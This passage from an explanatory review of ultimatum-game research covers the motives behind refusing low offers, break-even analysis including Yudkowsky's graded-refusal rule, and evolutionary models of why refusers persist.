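Negative reciprocity predicts this pattern. In Rotemberg's version, people are mildly altruistic and expect others to be too. A responder judges from the offer how altruistic the proposer is. If he falls below the minimum she expects of people, she gets angry and takes pleasure in harming him. She learns nothing about him from an offer drawn by lot, or from a low offer when his only alternative was worse, so she accepts both. Even when she is angry, she has no reason to refuse in an impunity game, because refusing would not harm him.

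Buskens and colleagues also lean towards reciprocity, but cautiously, because their experiment was not designed to separate it from inequity aversion. Responders kept frowning after they refused, even though refusing had made the two players equal again, and refusal was less closely related to envy than to anger.

### Strong reciprocity and two kinds of refuser

In the early 2000s, a group of theorists took refusals as evidence of strong reciprocity, which the anthropologist Frank Marlowe summarises as cooperating with cooperators, defecting on defectors and punishing even those who defect on third parties. If they were right, people who refuse low offers should also return favours, because both acts come from the same attachment to fairness.

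Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence*, tested whether people who refuse unfair offers also behave more generously in other games. Their participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, in which one player hands over money and relies on the other to return some. How readily people refused unfair offers did not correlate with how generously they behaved in the other games, including how much they repaid trust. Participants' later answers about their reasons suggested that they refused so as not to let someone impose an inferior status on them.

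Buskens and colleagues did find a link between concern for others' shares and refusal. They sorted responders by how they divided money between themselves and a stranger in a separate test. Those who cared about the stranger's share refused 46% of uneven ultimatum offers, compared with 27% for those who cared mainly about their own.

A finding by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014) may reconcile the two results. They identified two kinds of people who hold out for high offers: prosocial refusers, who also give generously as dictators, and spiteful refusers, who give little or nothing but won't accept similarly low offers from others. If a sample contains plenty of both, generosity and refusal will look unrelated. The Utrecht test has a category for competitive people, who want to come out ahead of others, but nobody in the sample fell into it. With few or no spiteful refusers, the prosocial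 ones would produce a positive link between generosity and refusal.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, try to fit both kinds into one model. They keep Fehr and Schmidt's *a* and *b* and add a moral concern of weight *k*. A person with this concern asks what she would earn if everyone acted as she does. She has to plan for both roles, so she chooses an offer and the minimum she would accept. If her minimum were higher than her offer, a copy of herself would reject the offer and she would earn nothing.

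As long as she would accept her own offer, the copies always agree, and the size of her minimum does not affect what they earn. The moral concern then matters only because it leaves a weight of 1 − *k* on her actual earnings. If she values money in proportion to its amount and judges each offer separately, the earlier condition becomes

(1 − *k*)*s* ≥ *a*(1 − 2*s*), or *s* ≥ *a* / (1 − *k* + 2*a*).

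If *a* is zero, her minimum is zero, however moral she is. If *a* is 0.2, her minimum is 14% with no moral concern and 22% with *k* = 0.5. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore call spite necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers, and say that morality amplifies its effect. They describe prosocial refusers as having a little spite and strong moral concern, and spiteful refusers as having a lot of spite and moderate moral concern.

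However, they acknowledge that what they call spite is equivalent in this setting to Fehr and Schmidt's *a*, the dislike of being behind, so their result does not show that refusers are malicious. The result also depends on which motives the model contains. The model has no term for the proposer's intentions, so only *a* could have made anyone refuse. The model also explains why a moral person might refuse more often without wanting to punish anyone for the sake of morality.

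They also estimated the parameters from choices that van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) had collected, and used them to predict behaviour in the dictator and ultimatum games. When they assumed three types of people, two types were predicted to set positive minimums. One of these was predicted to give nothing as dictator, and the other a substantial share. These two types match the two kinds of refuser, although the predicted minimums were well below those people actually set. The three types differed in *a* and *b* but hardly in moral concern.

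### Anger, pride and the brain

*I'm Worth More than That* (Dunn, Makarova and colleagues, 2010) suggests that refusing is not simply a loss of temper. In the study, 44 volunteers in Cambridge answered 20 offers, each a share of £10, with half supposedly coming from a computer. They refused 55% of the unfair ones. Those who described themselves as generally in good spirits refused more (a correlation of 0.48), and those prone to distress and fear refused less (−0.42). "Strong" and "proud" were among the self-descriptions that best predicted refusal, while "hostile" and "irritable" did not predict it. How angry people said the unfair offers had made them was almost unrelated to how often they refused (0.09), although a weak link appeared after controlling for a tendency towards negative feelings.

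Dunn and colleagues suggest that people who refuse think they are worth more than the offer, and that people with a low opinion of themselves accept low offers. This resembles the wish to avoid an inferior status that Yamagishi and colleagues describe, but temperament also predicted refusals of the computer's offers, where no status was at stake. The comparison between human offers (0.50) and the computer's (0.34) is rough because the study had only 44 people. The researchers also supplied all the offers themselves and did not correct for running many tests.

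*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026), a review of 31 studies, cites Riepl and colleagues (2016), who found that people in a bad mood refused more unfair offers. It also reports that Espín and colleagues (2015) linked refusal to impatience as well as spite. People who refuse in order to be treated better later should be patient, so the link to impatience counts against long-term calculation as the usual motive.

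Brain studies have mostly supported the view that refusers fail to control their anger, but they do not settle the question. Activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with anger and disgust, correlates with a higher refusal rate. Dunn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people refused more after their levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in regulating emotion, were lowered. They cite studies of patients with frontal lobe damage as well, who often have trouble controlling anger and also refuse more. In an ordinary ultimatum game, though, refusing both punishes the proposer and evens out the payoffs, so researchers cannot tell from a brain scan which of these the refuser wanted. Buskens and colleagues recorded brain activity in both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. About 0.3 seconds after an uneven offer, they saw a signal that they interpret as a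 reaction to a broken expectation. It appeared only in the ultimatum game, was stronger in prosocial responders, and predicted which of them would refuse. Frowning did not predict refusal, and prosocial responders whose resting brain activity marked them as prone to anger refused no more often than others. These links are also correlations, and they rest on about 20 uneven offers per person.

### Which motives make a standing disposition?

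Responders with different motives stop refusing for different reasons. For each motive, the table shows how a responder would treat a low offer if that were her only motive.

| Motive | Proposer chose the split | A lottery chose it for two people | Refusing harms nobody else and nobody learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind | refuse | refuse | accept |
| Spiteful taste | refuse | refuse | accept |
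| Negative reciprocity | refuse | accept | accept |
| Concern for reputation | refuse if others learn of it | accept, unless it looks weak | accept |
| Anger that overrides consequences | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Pride | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Concern for reputation is the most calculating of these motives. It explains the refusals that disappeared when Ma and colleagues left responders alone in the cubicle, and those that became less common in the open version of Abbink's game as the last round approached. A responder who refuses only to protect her reputation has no disposition to refuse, because her minimum acceptable offer drops to zero when nobody is watching.

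A responder moved by envy, spite or reciprocity makes a different kind of calculation. She weighs what refusing costs her against the harm it does to the proposer, and accepts if it does none. Her weights stay the same in every ultimatum game, so she rejects the same low offers whether or not anyone is watching, including the last one she will ever receive. That is a standing disposition, limited to cases where refusing does harm. It fits the finding that covered refusals hardly declined over eight rounds, and the drop in refusals from 33.3% to 6.5% in Utrecht.

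Only anger or pride would keep a responder refusing when refusal achieves nothing. Yamagishi and colleagues had this disposition in mind when they described emotion as a commitment. The evidence for it is strongest where people played once and had no other game to compare it with, and weakest where they could see that the proposer would keep his money either way.

If a proposer signs a contract that binds him to keep 9 euros out of 10, the responder's motive affects whether it helps him. An envious or spiteful responder treats him like a proposer who was free to offer more, because refusing still destroys his 9 euros. A reciprocal responder first has to decide whether to blame him for signing the contract.

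## Does refusing protect the refuser, and how much refusal is enough?

A proposer who wants money needs to know how often responders refuse low offers, but not why, because the refusal rate determines whether a low offer pays. Refusal can therefore protect responders whatever their motive, if it happens often enough and proposers expect it.

### What the prospect of refusal adds to offers

Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, shows how far proposers expect refusals. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games with and without real money. When they paid the players, the results of the two games differed significantly, both for a small sum and for one twice as large. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what ultimatum proposers offer.

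In the pooled results of *Social preferences across different populations*, ultimatum proposers offered 41.5% of the sum on average, and dictators gave 25.3%. Correcting for selective publication changes these averages to 42.6% and 30.6%. Proposers therefore offer 12 to 16 percentage points more when the other player can refuse.

Responders lose some of this gain by refusing. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, offers averaged 40% of the sum, and responders refused about a sixth of them, mostly the low ones. Responders must therefore have taken home roughly 34% of the sum or slightly more, which is still more than dictators give. Proposers kept about half of the sum, much less than the 70% to 75% that dictators keep.

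Fear of refusal explains only part of the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator giving. Proposers in Mongolia offered half even though responders there accepted almost anything, so some people offer more than they need to avoid refusal. A proposer may also feel that someone whose agreement he needs has a better claim to the money than a bystander, even if he doesn't expect her to refuse. The gap depends heavily on how much people give when they can't be refused. It is about 18 points in the most developed countries and 6 in the least developed, where it is not statistically significant. Ultimatum offers are similar in the two groups (38.3% and 42.5%), but dictators give 20.6% in the most developed countries and 36.5% in the least.

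Experiments that change how responders behave give better evidence that fear of refusal matters. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told some responders the average offer before they answered. These responders refused more often, and proposers offered more. Telling responders the size of the sum had a similar effect on refusals and offers.

### When does a low offer pay?

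Suppose a proposer can offer half of the sum and be sure of acceptance, or offer 20% and risk refusal. If responders accept the low offer with probability p, it earns the proposer 0.8p of the sum on average. This is more than the 0.5 he gets from an even split only if p is above 0.625. Responders therefore have to refuse more than 37.5% of low offers for such offers to earn less than an even split.

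In the Utrecht experiment, responders refused a third of 80:20 offers, so these offers earned proposers about 0.53 of the sum on average, slightly more than the 0.5 from an accepted equal split. Responders got 0.13 on average from these offers, when they could have had 0.2 by always accepting. They would have had to refuse about four percentage points more often to remove the proposers' advantage. Proposers also knew that a refusal would cost them nothing in half of the games, which raised their average return from an 80:20 offer to about 0.67. They still offered half more often than not, so fear of refusal was not the only thing restraining them.

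In the covered response game in Bonn and Jerusalem, responders refused uneven offers often enough to make them less profitable than an equal split, but only when proposers saw each refusal at once. Uneven offers then earned proposers 4.75 points on average, compared with 5 from an equal split. When refusals were hidden, uneven offers earned 6.2 points on average.

Fewer refusals are enough to deter a less greedy offer. Offering 30% earns a proposer more than a guaranteed half only if responders accept more than 71.4% of the time. According to CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%, so offering them that share would have earned a proposer less than 40% of the sum on average.

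In all of these cases, the proposer cannot tell one responder from another, so he bases his offer on the average refusal rate. A responder who refuses more than others bears the whole cost of her refusals but shares the benefit with everyone who plays her role. Her strictness earns her more than it costs only if proposers can learn about it.

### Refusing just often enough

The break-even calculation suggests a rule for a responder whose policy proposers do know. In *Ultimatum Game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about decision theory and AI, informally proposes graded refusal, in which the responder refuses an unfair offer with a probability just high enough that the proposer can't expect to gain more from it than from a fair one.

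Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, a person judges an act by what it causes, so a responder should accept 1 dollar out of 10. Under logical decision theory, the alternative that Yudkowsky favours, she also considers that the proposer may have predicted her answer before making his offer, so how she answers low offers can affect which offers she gets.

This reasoning by itself would justify demanding far more than an equal split. If the proposer predicts the responder's answers and just takes the best deal available, she should refuse anything under 9 dollars, and he will offer 9. But he can reason in the same way and refuse to offer more than 1. Yudkowsky's solution is to start from a share that both players could recognise as fair, such as half.

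She could then refuse every offer below 5 dollars, but two people whose ideas of a fair share differed by a cent would both get nothing. If she accepted every offer, proposers would offer her as little as possible. Under graded refusal, she accepts any offer that leaves the proposer with no more than his fair share f. If he demands a larger amount d, she accepts with a probability just below f/d, so he earns just below f on average.

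With f = 5, the rule works as follows:

| Proposer demands | She accepts with probability just below | He earns on average | She earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accepts | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5/6 (83%) | just under 5 | about 3.33 |
| 9 | 5/9 (56%) | just under 5 | about 0.56 |

The proposer gains nothing on average by demanding more than 5, because refusals cancel out the excess. The responder still gets something on average, though refusals also take part of her share. When he demands 6, a sixth of the sum is lost on average, and when he demands 9, four ninths is lost.

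Other rules would also deter a greedy proposer. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a 2024 essay that applies Yudkowsky's idea to threats in general, suggested accepting an offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so an offer of 40% is accepted 40% of the time. The proposer again does best by offering half, but the players end up with nothing far more often than under graded refusal, which uses the highest acceptance probability that still makes a greedy offer unprofitable.

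### How people's refusals compare

*Ultimatum Game* lists acceptance rates from one experiment with 10 dollars, and approximate rates for participants who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. The table compares these rates with graded refusal. The proposer's earnings are the amount he keeps multiplied by the acceptance rate.

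| Offer | Graded refusal accepts just below | All responders accepted | Proposer's average | High scorers accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against responders in general, a proposer earns the most on average by offering 5 dollars, 6 cents more than with the next best offer. People refuse offers of 4 dollars just often enough to make 5 the better choice. The high scorers refuse them less often than that, so a proposer who knew he faced one would earn 57 cents more on average by offering 4 dollars than by offering 5.

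People refuse offers below 4 dollars much more often than deterrence requires. They turn down 55% of 3-dollar offers, though refusing a little over 29% would be enough. They collect an average of 1.35 dollars per 3-dollar offer, compared with about 2.14 under graded refusal. Their acceptance rates for offers of 1 to 3 dollars are closer to the harsher rule that the essay's reader suggested.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern more vengeful than his own rule, and suggests that it may make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept nearly anything. Suppose most responders accept 3 dollars 70% of the time, which earns a proposer 4.90 on average, and doves accept it 90% of the time, which earns him 6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 pays better than offering 5, so the others must refuse more often to make 5 the better offer. But the measured acceptance rates already include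 any doves, and at those rates a proposer who offers 3 earns only 3.15 on average. Doves therefore cannot explain why people as a group refuse so much more than necessary.

The rates also don't show that anyone refuses at random. If 45 responders in 100 always accepted 3 dollars and 55 never did, the average acceptance rate would be the same as if each had a 45% chance of accepting. Most responders behave as if they have a fixed minimum, according to Güth and Kocher. A proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds either way, but with fixed minimums, the strictest responders bear most of the cost of deterring low offers.

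### When both sides think they are being fair

Graded refusal treats a proposer who sincerely holds a different standard of fairness the same way as a greedy one. Suppose the proposer believes that 6 dollars is his fair share, perhaps because he won his role in a quiz, and the responder believes that 5 is. If he insists on 6, she refuses one time in six. If he believes that 5.01 is fair, she refuses about one time in 500. The expected loss from refusals grows with the size of the disagreement. A responder with a fixed minimum of 5 would refuse every time in both cases.

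Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) contains an earlier version of the idea. Two players play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each earns 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always betray. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. If you accept that deal, you reward people for having a skewed idea of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them, because they would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

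In the discussion of the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful arrangement, in which each player receives what the other considers a fair share for them. If the proposer thinks 6 and 4 is fair and the responder thinks 5 and 5 is, he gets 5, she gets 4, and one dollar goes to nobody. Both do at least as well as under graded refusal. The weakness is that his claim affects only her share. If he claims 9, he still gets 5, but she gets only 1. Another reader pointed out that a player whose claim doesn't affect his own payoff might choose the one that hurts the other most, and that the slightest malice or error would be enough to make him do so. This is why the acceptance probability in graded refusal has to be just below f/d rather than equal to it.

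None of these schemes settles what is fair. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and discusses how to defend it. A responder who thinks 8 dollars is her fair share can apply graded refusal as consistently as one who thinks 5 is, and a proposer who wants only money will give in to her if he knows her policy. Yudkowsky therefore wants proposers to resist excessive claims too. A proposer facing a responder who accepts nothing less than 9 dollars should offer it with a probability of at most 55%, so that she gains nothing by demanding more than half. Excessive claims are unprofitable only if both proposers and responders are willing to lose money to resist them.

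### Should a responder lower her standard?

A responder who keeps refusing offers from people who all seem to think 4 dollars is fair may be wrong about what is fair. Readers of the 2024 essay disagreed about what she should do. One argued that if she never revises her standard, she could lose almost as much as if she never gave in, because people can differ on many issues in real bargains. If she does revise it, proposers can exploit her by persisting.

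Graded refusal makes this problem worse because it is so gentle. A proposer who demands 6 against a responder with f = 5 loses only a few cents a round on average compared with asking for 5. If his persistence convinces her that 6 is fair, he gains a dollar in every later round. A harsher rule would make that persistence expensive, so a responder who expects to learn from others' offers may have good reason to refuse more often than the break-even calculation requires.

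The essay's reply is that whether to revise a standard depends on the reason for revising it. Children who play together can learn from each other's claims how much effort a task takes, so it makes sense for them to move towards a common standard. A responder facing strangers who may be trying to exploit her probably shouldn't revise hers, and certainly not towards a lopsided split. In practice, people's standards do follow local custom, but a standard learned from other offers is only as fair as those offers.

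### When the proposer can try again

Graded refusal assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. Suppose instead that the proposer can make a second offer, and that the responder, after refusing once, accepts only an equal split. He demands $9 and she accepts five times in nine. The other four times, he offers $5 and she accepts. On average he earns about $7.20 and she earns about $2.80. As long as he can fall back on an equal split at no cost, any chance of success makes the greedy first offer worthwhile.

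The reply in the discussion was that she should refuse every unfair offer until the proposer's last one, and only then leave the answer to chance. But this requires her to know which offer is the last. A reader objected that people sometimes come back with a better offer for honest reasons, such as another buyer falling through, and she can't always tell this from a tactic. Nobody in the discussion found a rule that allows for honest second offers and cannot be exploited.

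### A proposer who cannot yield

The remaining case is a proposer who has signed a contract to keep 9 dollars or get nothing. According to the 2024 essay, the responder should treat this demand like any other and accept with a probability just below 5/9. A proposer who knew the responder's rule would have no reason to sign.

Some demands that cannot change are nobody's choice, which makes it harder to know when to refuse. Yudkowsky's example is a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which a farmer would be foolish to refuse. A reader of the essay adds a boulder rolling towards a car, where the driver should obviously swerve. But if responders give way to anything that can't respond to them, proposers have an incentive to appear unable to respond. A proposer might send an employee with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff. The essay's defenders answer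 that the responder should look for whoever set up the demand and profits from it.

People seem to draw a similar distinction, since they accept 2 dollars out of 10 more readily when the experimenter left the proposer no fairer option. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people act as if proposers had reasoned about how they would respond. Negative reciprocity predicts the same behaviour without any such reasoning. The result doesn't show how well people can spot a proposer who has secretly limited his own options.

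A more basic objection is that the two sides are in the same position. The responder wants to keep to her policy of refusal whatever the proposer commits to, so that he won't commit, while he wants to keep to his commitment whatever her policy is, so that she will give way. One reader of the essay argued that nothing in the logic of the game favours her over him. Responders might have an advantage if they cooperate with each other, but other asymmetries could favour proposers. Yudkowsky acknowledges on his page that no one has formally derived the solution from a theory of rational choice.

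If proposers cannot find out an individual responder's policy, a proposer's earnings again depend on how often responders in general accept low offers. A proposer bound by contract to keep 9 of the 10 dollars earns more on average than a sure 5 dollars only if more than 56% of responders accept the remaining dollar. In the experiment listed in *Ultimatum Game*, 20% accepted a dollar from a proposer who was free to offer more, so the contract would earn more than an even split only if it nearly tripled that rate.

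## Did evolution favour people who refuse?

When proposers cannot tell one responder from another, a refusal helps every responder, but only the responder who refuses loses the offer. Over many generations, people who accepted low offers and let others refuse should have had slightly more to live on, and so slightly more surviving children. Natural selection should then have removed refusers, unless refusing also benefited them in some other way.

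Theorists study this question with models of a population in which each member has a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because the people who use them have more children or because others copy them. In the simplest model of the ultimatum game, responders end up accepting every positive offer and proposers end up offering next to nothing. The table lists five explanations for why real people behave differently.

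| Explanation | Why refusers survive | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Proposers offer more to people they know will refuse | Refusers get better offers where proposers can recognise them |
| Noise | Selection removes cheap mistakes slowly | Zero is the most common minimum, and higher minimums are steadily rarer |
| Spite | Refusing harms a competitor more than the refuser | People who refuse low offers also make them |
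| Repeated dealings | Refusing pays when the same people meet again | People treat strangers as if they will meet them again |
| Cultural norms | Groups teach and enforce a standard | Standards differ between societies and serve the group |

### Better offers for known refusers

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that moral emotions evolved because they commit people to acts that do not benefit them at the time. Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar proposal in 1987. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) applies the idea to the ultimatum game, where a disposition to refuse can raise a responder's fitness even though each refusal lowers it.

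Suppose the sum to be divided is 1. Accepters take any offer, and refusers turn down anything below 0.4. The proposer recognises a refuser with probability q and offers her 0.4. Otherwise he offers 0.05, which accepters take and refusers turn down. Refusers therefore earn 0.4q on average and accepters earn 0.05, so refusers do better if q is above 1/8.

This threshold is the usual offer divided by the refuser's minimum. If proposers usually offered 0.2 and the refuser's minimum was 0.4, proposers would have to recognise half of the refusers for refusing to be worthwhile. Commitment is therefore easiest to establish where people who don't refuse get almost nothing.

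Once refusers are common, proposers have a reason to make better offers even when they cannot tell whether a responder would refuse. An offer of 0.4, which everyone accepts, earns the proposer 0.6. An offer of 0.05 earns him 0.95(1 − r) on average, where r is the share of refusers among these responders. The higher offer earns more once r exceeds 7/19, or about 37%. Above that share, refusers get 0.4 from everybody and lose nothing by being disposed to refuse. Accepters also get 0.4, except from proposers who discover that they would take less. So refusers mainly need proposers to recognise them while they are still rare.

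Nowak, Page and Sigmund simulated this process in 2000. Each individual in their model had a usual offer and a minimum they would accept. If a proposer learned that a responder had accepted less than the proposer's usual offer, the proposer lowered the offer to that amount. Accepting a poor offer therefore earned a little money immediately but led to worse offers later.

Reputation is only one way to find out what someone will accept, so Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced the record of past behaviour in this model with a fixed probability that the proposer knows the responder's minimum. They also let proposers raise their offers to satisfy a strict responder, whereas Nowak's proposers could only lower theirs. The most a proposer would offer to match a known minimum evolved too.

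In their simulations, the average minimum offer that responders accept rises with the probability that proposers know it. Proposers also offer more to responders whose minimum they don't know, because refusers still turn down low offers from proposers who haven't recognised them. If proposers always know the minimum, it becomes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the responder ends up with nearly everything.

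Real responders don't demand nearly everything. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that minimums above half did not evolve because the rules of the game make it easier for proposers to commit than for responders. They also acknowledge that they set the probability of recognition themselves, although it should evolve too. Proposers want to know every responder's minimum and strict responders want to reveal theirs, but lenient responders would rather hide theirs.

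The example also assumes that a proposer cannot choose his partner. If he can, he may avoid someone he recognises as a refuser, since he keeps 0.6 with her and 0.95 with an accepter. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that partner choice works against refusers, although it favours committed people in trust games, where everyone wants a partner who will pay them back. Commitment to refusing is therefore most advantageous among people who cannot easily avoid each other.

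The commitment account explains why responders care who is responsible for an offer. A responder gains nothing from being disposed to refuse when the offer is drawn at random or the proposer has no fairer option, because her disposition cannot change the offer. People do refuse less often in these cases.

### Mistakes that cost little

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to recognise refusers. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) later developed a similar one in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In both, a responder who refuses a small offer loses little, while the proposer loses a lot. Selection removes small mistakes more slowly than large ones, so some people who refuse small offers always remain. Proposers then do better if they offer enough to satisfy most of them.

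Selection would eventually remove all mistakes if new ones didn't keep appearing. In the models, new mistakes appear as mutations, which are random changes of strategy. A mutation can represent a genetic change, or an experiment or a misunderstanding when one person copies another.

Gale and colleagues divided a sum of 40 units, with proposers and responders drawn from two very large populations. If π is the average payoff of all proposers, the share x of proposers who make a particular offer changes at the rate

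(1 − δ)(π′ − π)x + δ(1/n − x),

where π′ is the payoff from that offer, n is the number of possible offers and δ is the mutation rate. The first part makes an offer more common if it earns more than average. The second part pulls every offer towards the same share of the population, 1/n. A matching equation describes the responders' minimums.

Rand and colleagues simulated 100 individuals, each with an offer and a minimum between 0 and 1. Everyone played everyone else in both roles. At each step, one individual died at random and the child of another took its place. An individual's chance of being that parent was proportional to e^(wπ), where π is its average payoff and w is the strength of selection. If w is close to zero, who reproduces is almost random. Occasionally the child received a random new strategy instead of its parent's.

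Over a range of settings, the average offer was between 30% and 50% of the sum and the average minimum between 25% and 40%, much as in laboratory experiments. Rand and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people who were more uncertain about how well others were doing made higher offers and set higher minimums. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that noise keeps offers and minimums high.

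Akdeniz and van Veelen object to how both models produce mutations. Rand and colleagues drew each new minimum at random, with equal probability, from the whole range, so the average mutant had a minimum of 0.5. If most people's minimum is 0.1, nine out of ten mutants will have a higher one. The mutants therefore push the average up, however much people lose by refusing.

To remove most of this bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to within 0.1 of the parent's value. Average offers and minimums fell considerably, and the researchers could restore them to laboratory levels only with much weaker selection or, in Gale's model, far more mutation. Their example for that model uses a mutation rate of 0.75, compared with 0.15 in the version with biased mutation.

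Weakening selection can produce almost any average up to 0.5, because without selection the strategies drift around the middle of the range. Matching the experimental average is therefore weak evidence for the model. The simulations also look unrealistic in other ways when selection is weak and mutations are rare. Nearly everyone has the same strategy at any given moment, but that strategy drifts across the whole range over time. Real people in the same population differ a lot, while averages differ much less between populations. Simulated offers and minimum acceptable offers also move almost independently, whereas in the small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, offers were related to what responders would accept.

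Their last objection is that zero is the most common minimum acceptable offer in models of this kind, but not among real responders. They conclude that a model can explain human refusals only if refusing, or being disposed to refuse, brings some benefit.

Rand and colleagues had anticipated some of these criticisms. They reported that results were qualitatively similar when mutants' strategies were close to their parents'. They also reported that, unless selection was strong, not just the average strategy but also the most common one had a minimum acceptable offer above zero. This conflicts with Akdeniz and van Veelen's claim that zero must be the most common minimum in models of this kind.

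One reason for the conflict may be that refusing can bring a benefit in Rand's model. Suppose there are only two types of player. Strict players offer 0.4 and refuse anything less, and lax players offer 0.1 and accept anything from 0.1 up. When the two meet and play both roles, the strict player earns 0.6 and the lax player earns 0.4. If the strict player had accepted the low offer, she would have earned 0.7 and the lax player 1.3. Refusing is a form of spite that costs her 0.1 and her competitor 0.9, which gives her an advantage. The strict type keeps this advantage only while it has few strategies to compete with, because a player who offered 0.4 but accepted everything would do better still.

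### Refusing to hurt a competitor

Selection depends on relative success, so a person can gain from a loss if her competitors lose more. Suppose N people compete only with each other, and one offers another a share s of a sum of 1. If the second person accepts, her earnings rise by s and the group's average rises by 1/N, so she falls relative to the average if s is below 1/N. She should therefore refuse anything under a third in a group of three, but only offers below 1% in a group of 100. Rand and colleagues note that this effect is negligible in all but the smallest groups.

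Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, studied negative assortment, a condition under which spite can spread more widely. Under negative assortment, players meet someone with a different strategy more often than chance would predict. The table shows why this matters, using offers of 5 or 1 out of 10. Each player takes both roles, and each cell gives the total earnings of the player named on the left.

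| | Meets a gamesman | Meets a spiteful player | Meets a fair player | Meets an easy rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamesman (offers 1, accepts anything) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Spiteful player (offers 1, refuses 1) | 9 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Fair player (offers 5, refuses 1) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Easy rider (offers 5, accepts anything) | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Two spiteful players earn nothing when they meet, so spite cannot spread if they meet often. But a spiteful player who meets a gamesman earns 9 and leaves him with 1. If spiteful players mostly meet other types, they can drive out the gamesmen. People who make fair offers then do well, because spiteful players have no reason to refuse those offers. Smead explained in *The dark side of fair play* (2014), a university news article, that "acting fairly protects you from spite".

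According to Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds*, easy riders survive alongside spiteful players. The table shows why, since an easy rider accepts a spiteful player's single euro and earns 6, while a fair player refuses it and earns 5. Negative assortment therefore makes fair offers more likely to evolve, but the people who make them don't refuse anything. The only remaining refusers are the spiteful players, who make low offers themselves.

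This fits the spiteful refusers that Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues identified in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (2014), but not the prosocial ones.

Forber and Smead's model also does not explain why people would keep meeting those unlike themselves. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, instead let everyone meet at random and assume that some players are prejudiced. These players treat each other better, and everyone else worse, than they otherwise would.

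In their model, offers and minimums are either 0.1 or 0.5. A prejudiced player who meets another raises a low offer by an amount e and lowers a high minimum by the same amount. With anyone else, he lowers a high offer and raises a low minimum. Suppose two prejudiced players are both spiteful, so each starts with an offer of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.5. If e is 0.15, each offers 0.25 and demands 0.35, so both refuse. If e is 0.25, each offers 0.35 and demands 0.25, so both accept. Once e rises above 0.2, these spiteful players avoid the losses from meeting each other that put them at a disadvantage in the table.

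In simulations with 100 players and strong selection, about half of the population used spiteful strategies once e passed 0.2. Patra and colleagues found no such jump when prejudiced players were hostile to others but did not favour each other.

The model is not supported by experimental data, and it assumes that prejudiced players can tell whether someone else is prejudiced too. It also predicts that people will be lenient towards their own group, but in one experiment people refused offers from members of their own group more often than offers from outsiders.

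### Habits from repeated dealings

Refusing may benefit people in everyday life because they meet again. Suppose a responder who refuses 0.05 today will get offers of 0.4 instead of 0.05 from the same proposer in every later round. Refusing costs her 0.05 once and gains her 0.35 in each later round, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is more than one in seven. *Gene–culture interaction and the evolution of the human sense of fairness* describes a related view, that people evolved to react to unfairness because long-term cooperation lasts only if partners share what they gain.

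To explain refusals in one-off experiments, we also have to assume that people carry the habit over to strangers. Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that people used to deal with someone they would never meet again so rarely that it was not worth treating those encounters differently.

Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people do treat them differently. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people respond quite accurately to how likely another round is. In an ultimatum experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), some proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted or refused from others. Responders set higher minimums when proposers had this information, so they understood that a reputation for refusing was useful. But their minimums stayed above zero when proposers had no such information, and this remaining refusal needs an explanation.

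They also doubt that repetition would favour equal splits. Suppose two people divide 10 euros every day and take turns as proposer. If the proposer always takes everything, each gets 10 euros every other day. If they always split equally, each gets 5 euros a day, which adds up to the same total over time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperating makes both players better off.

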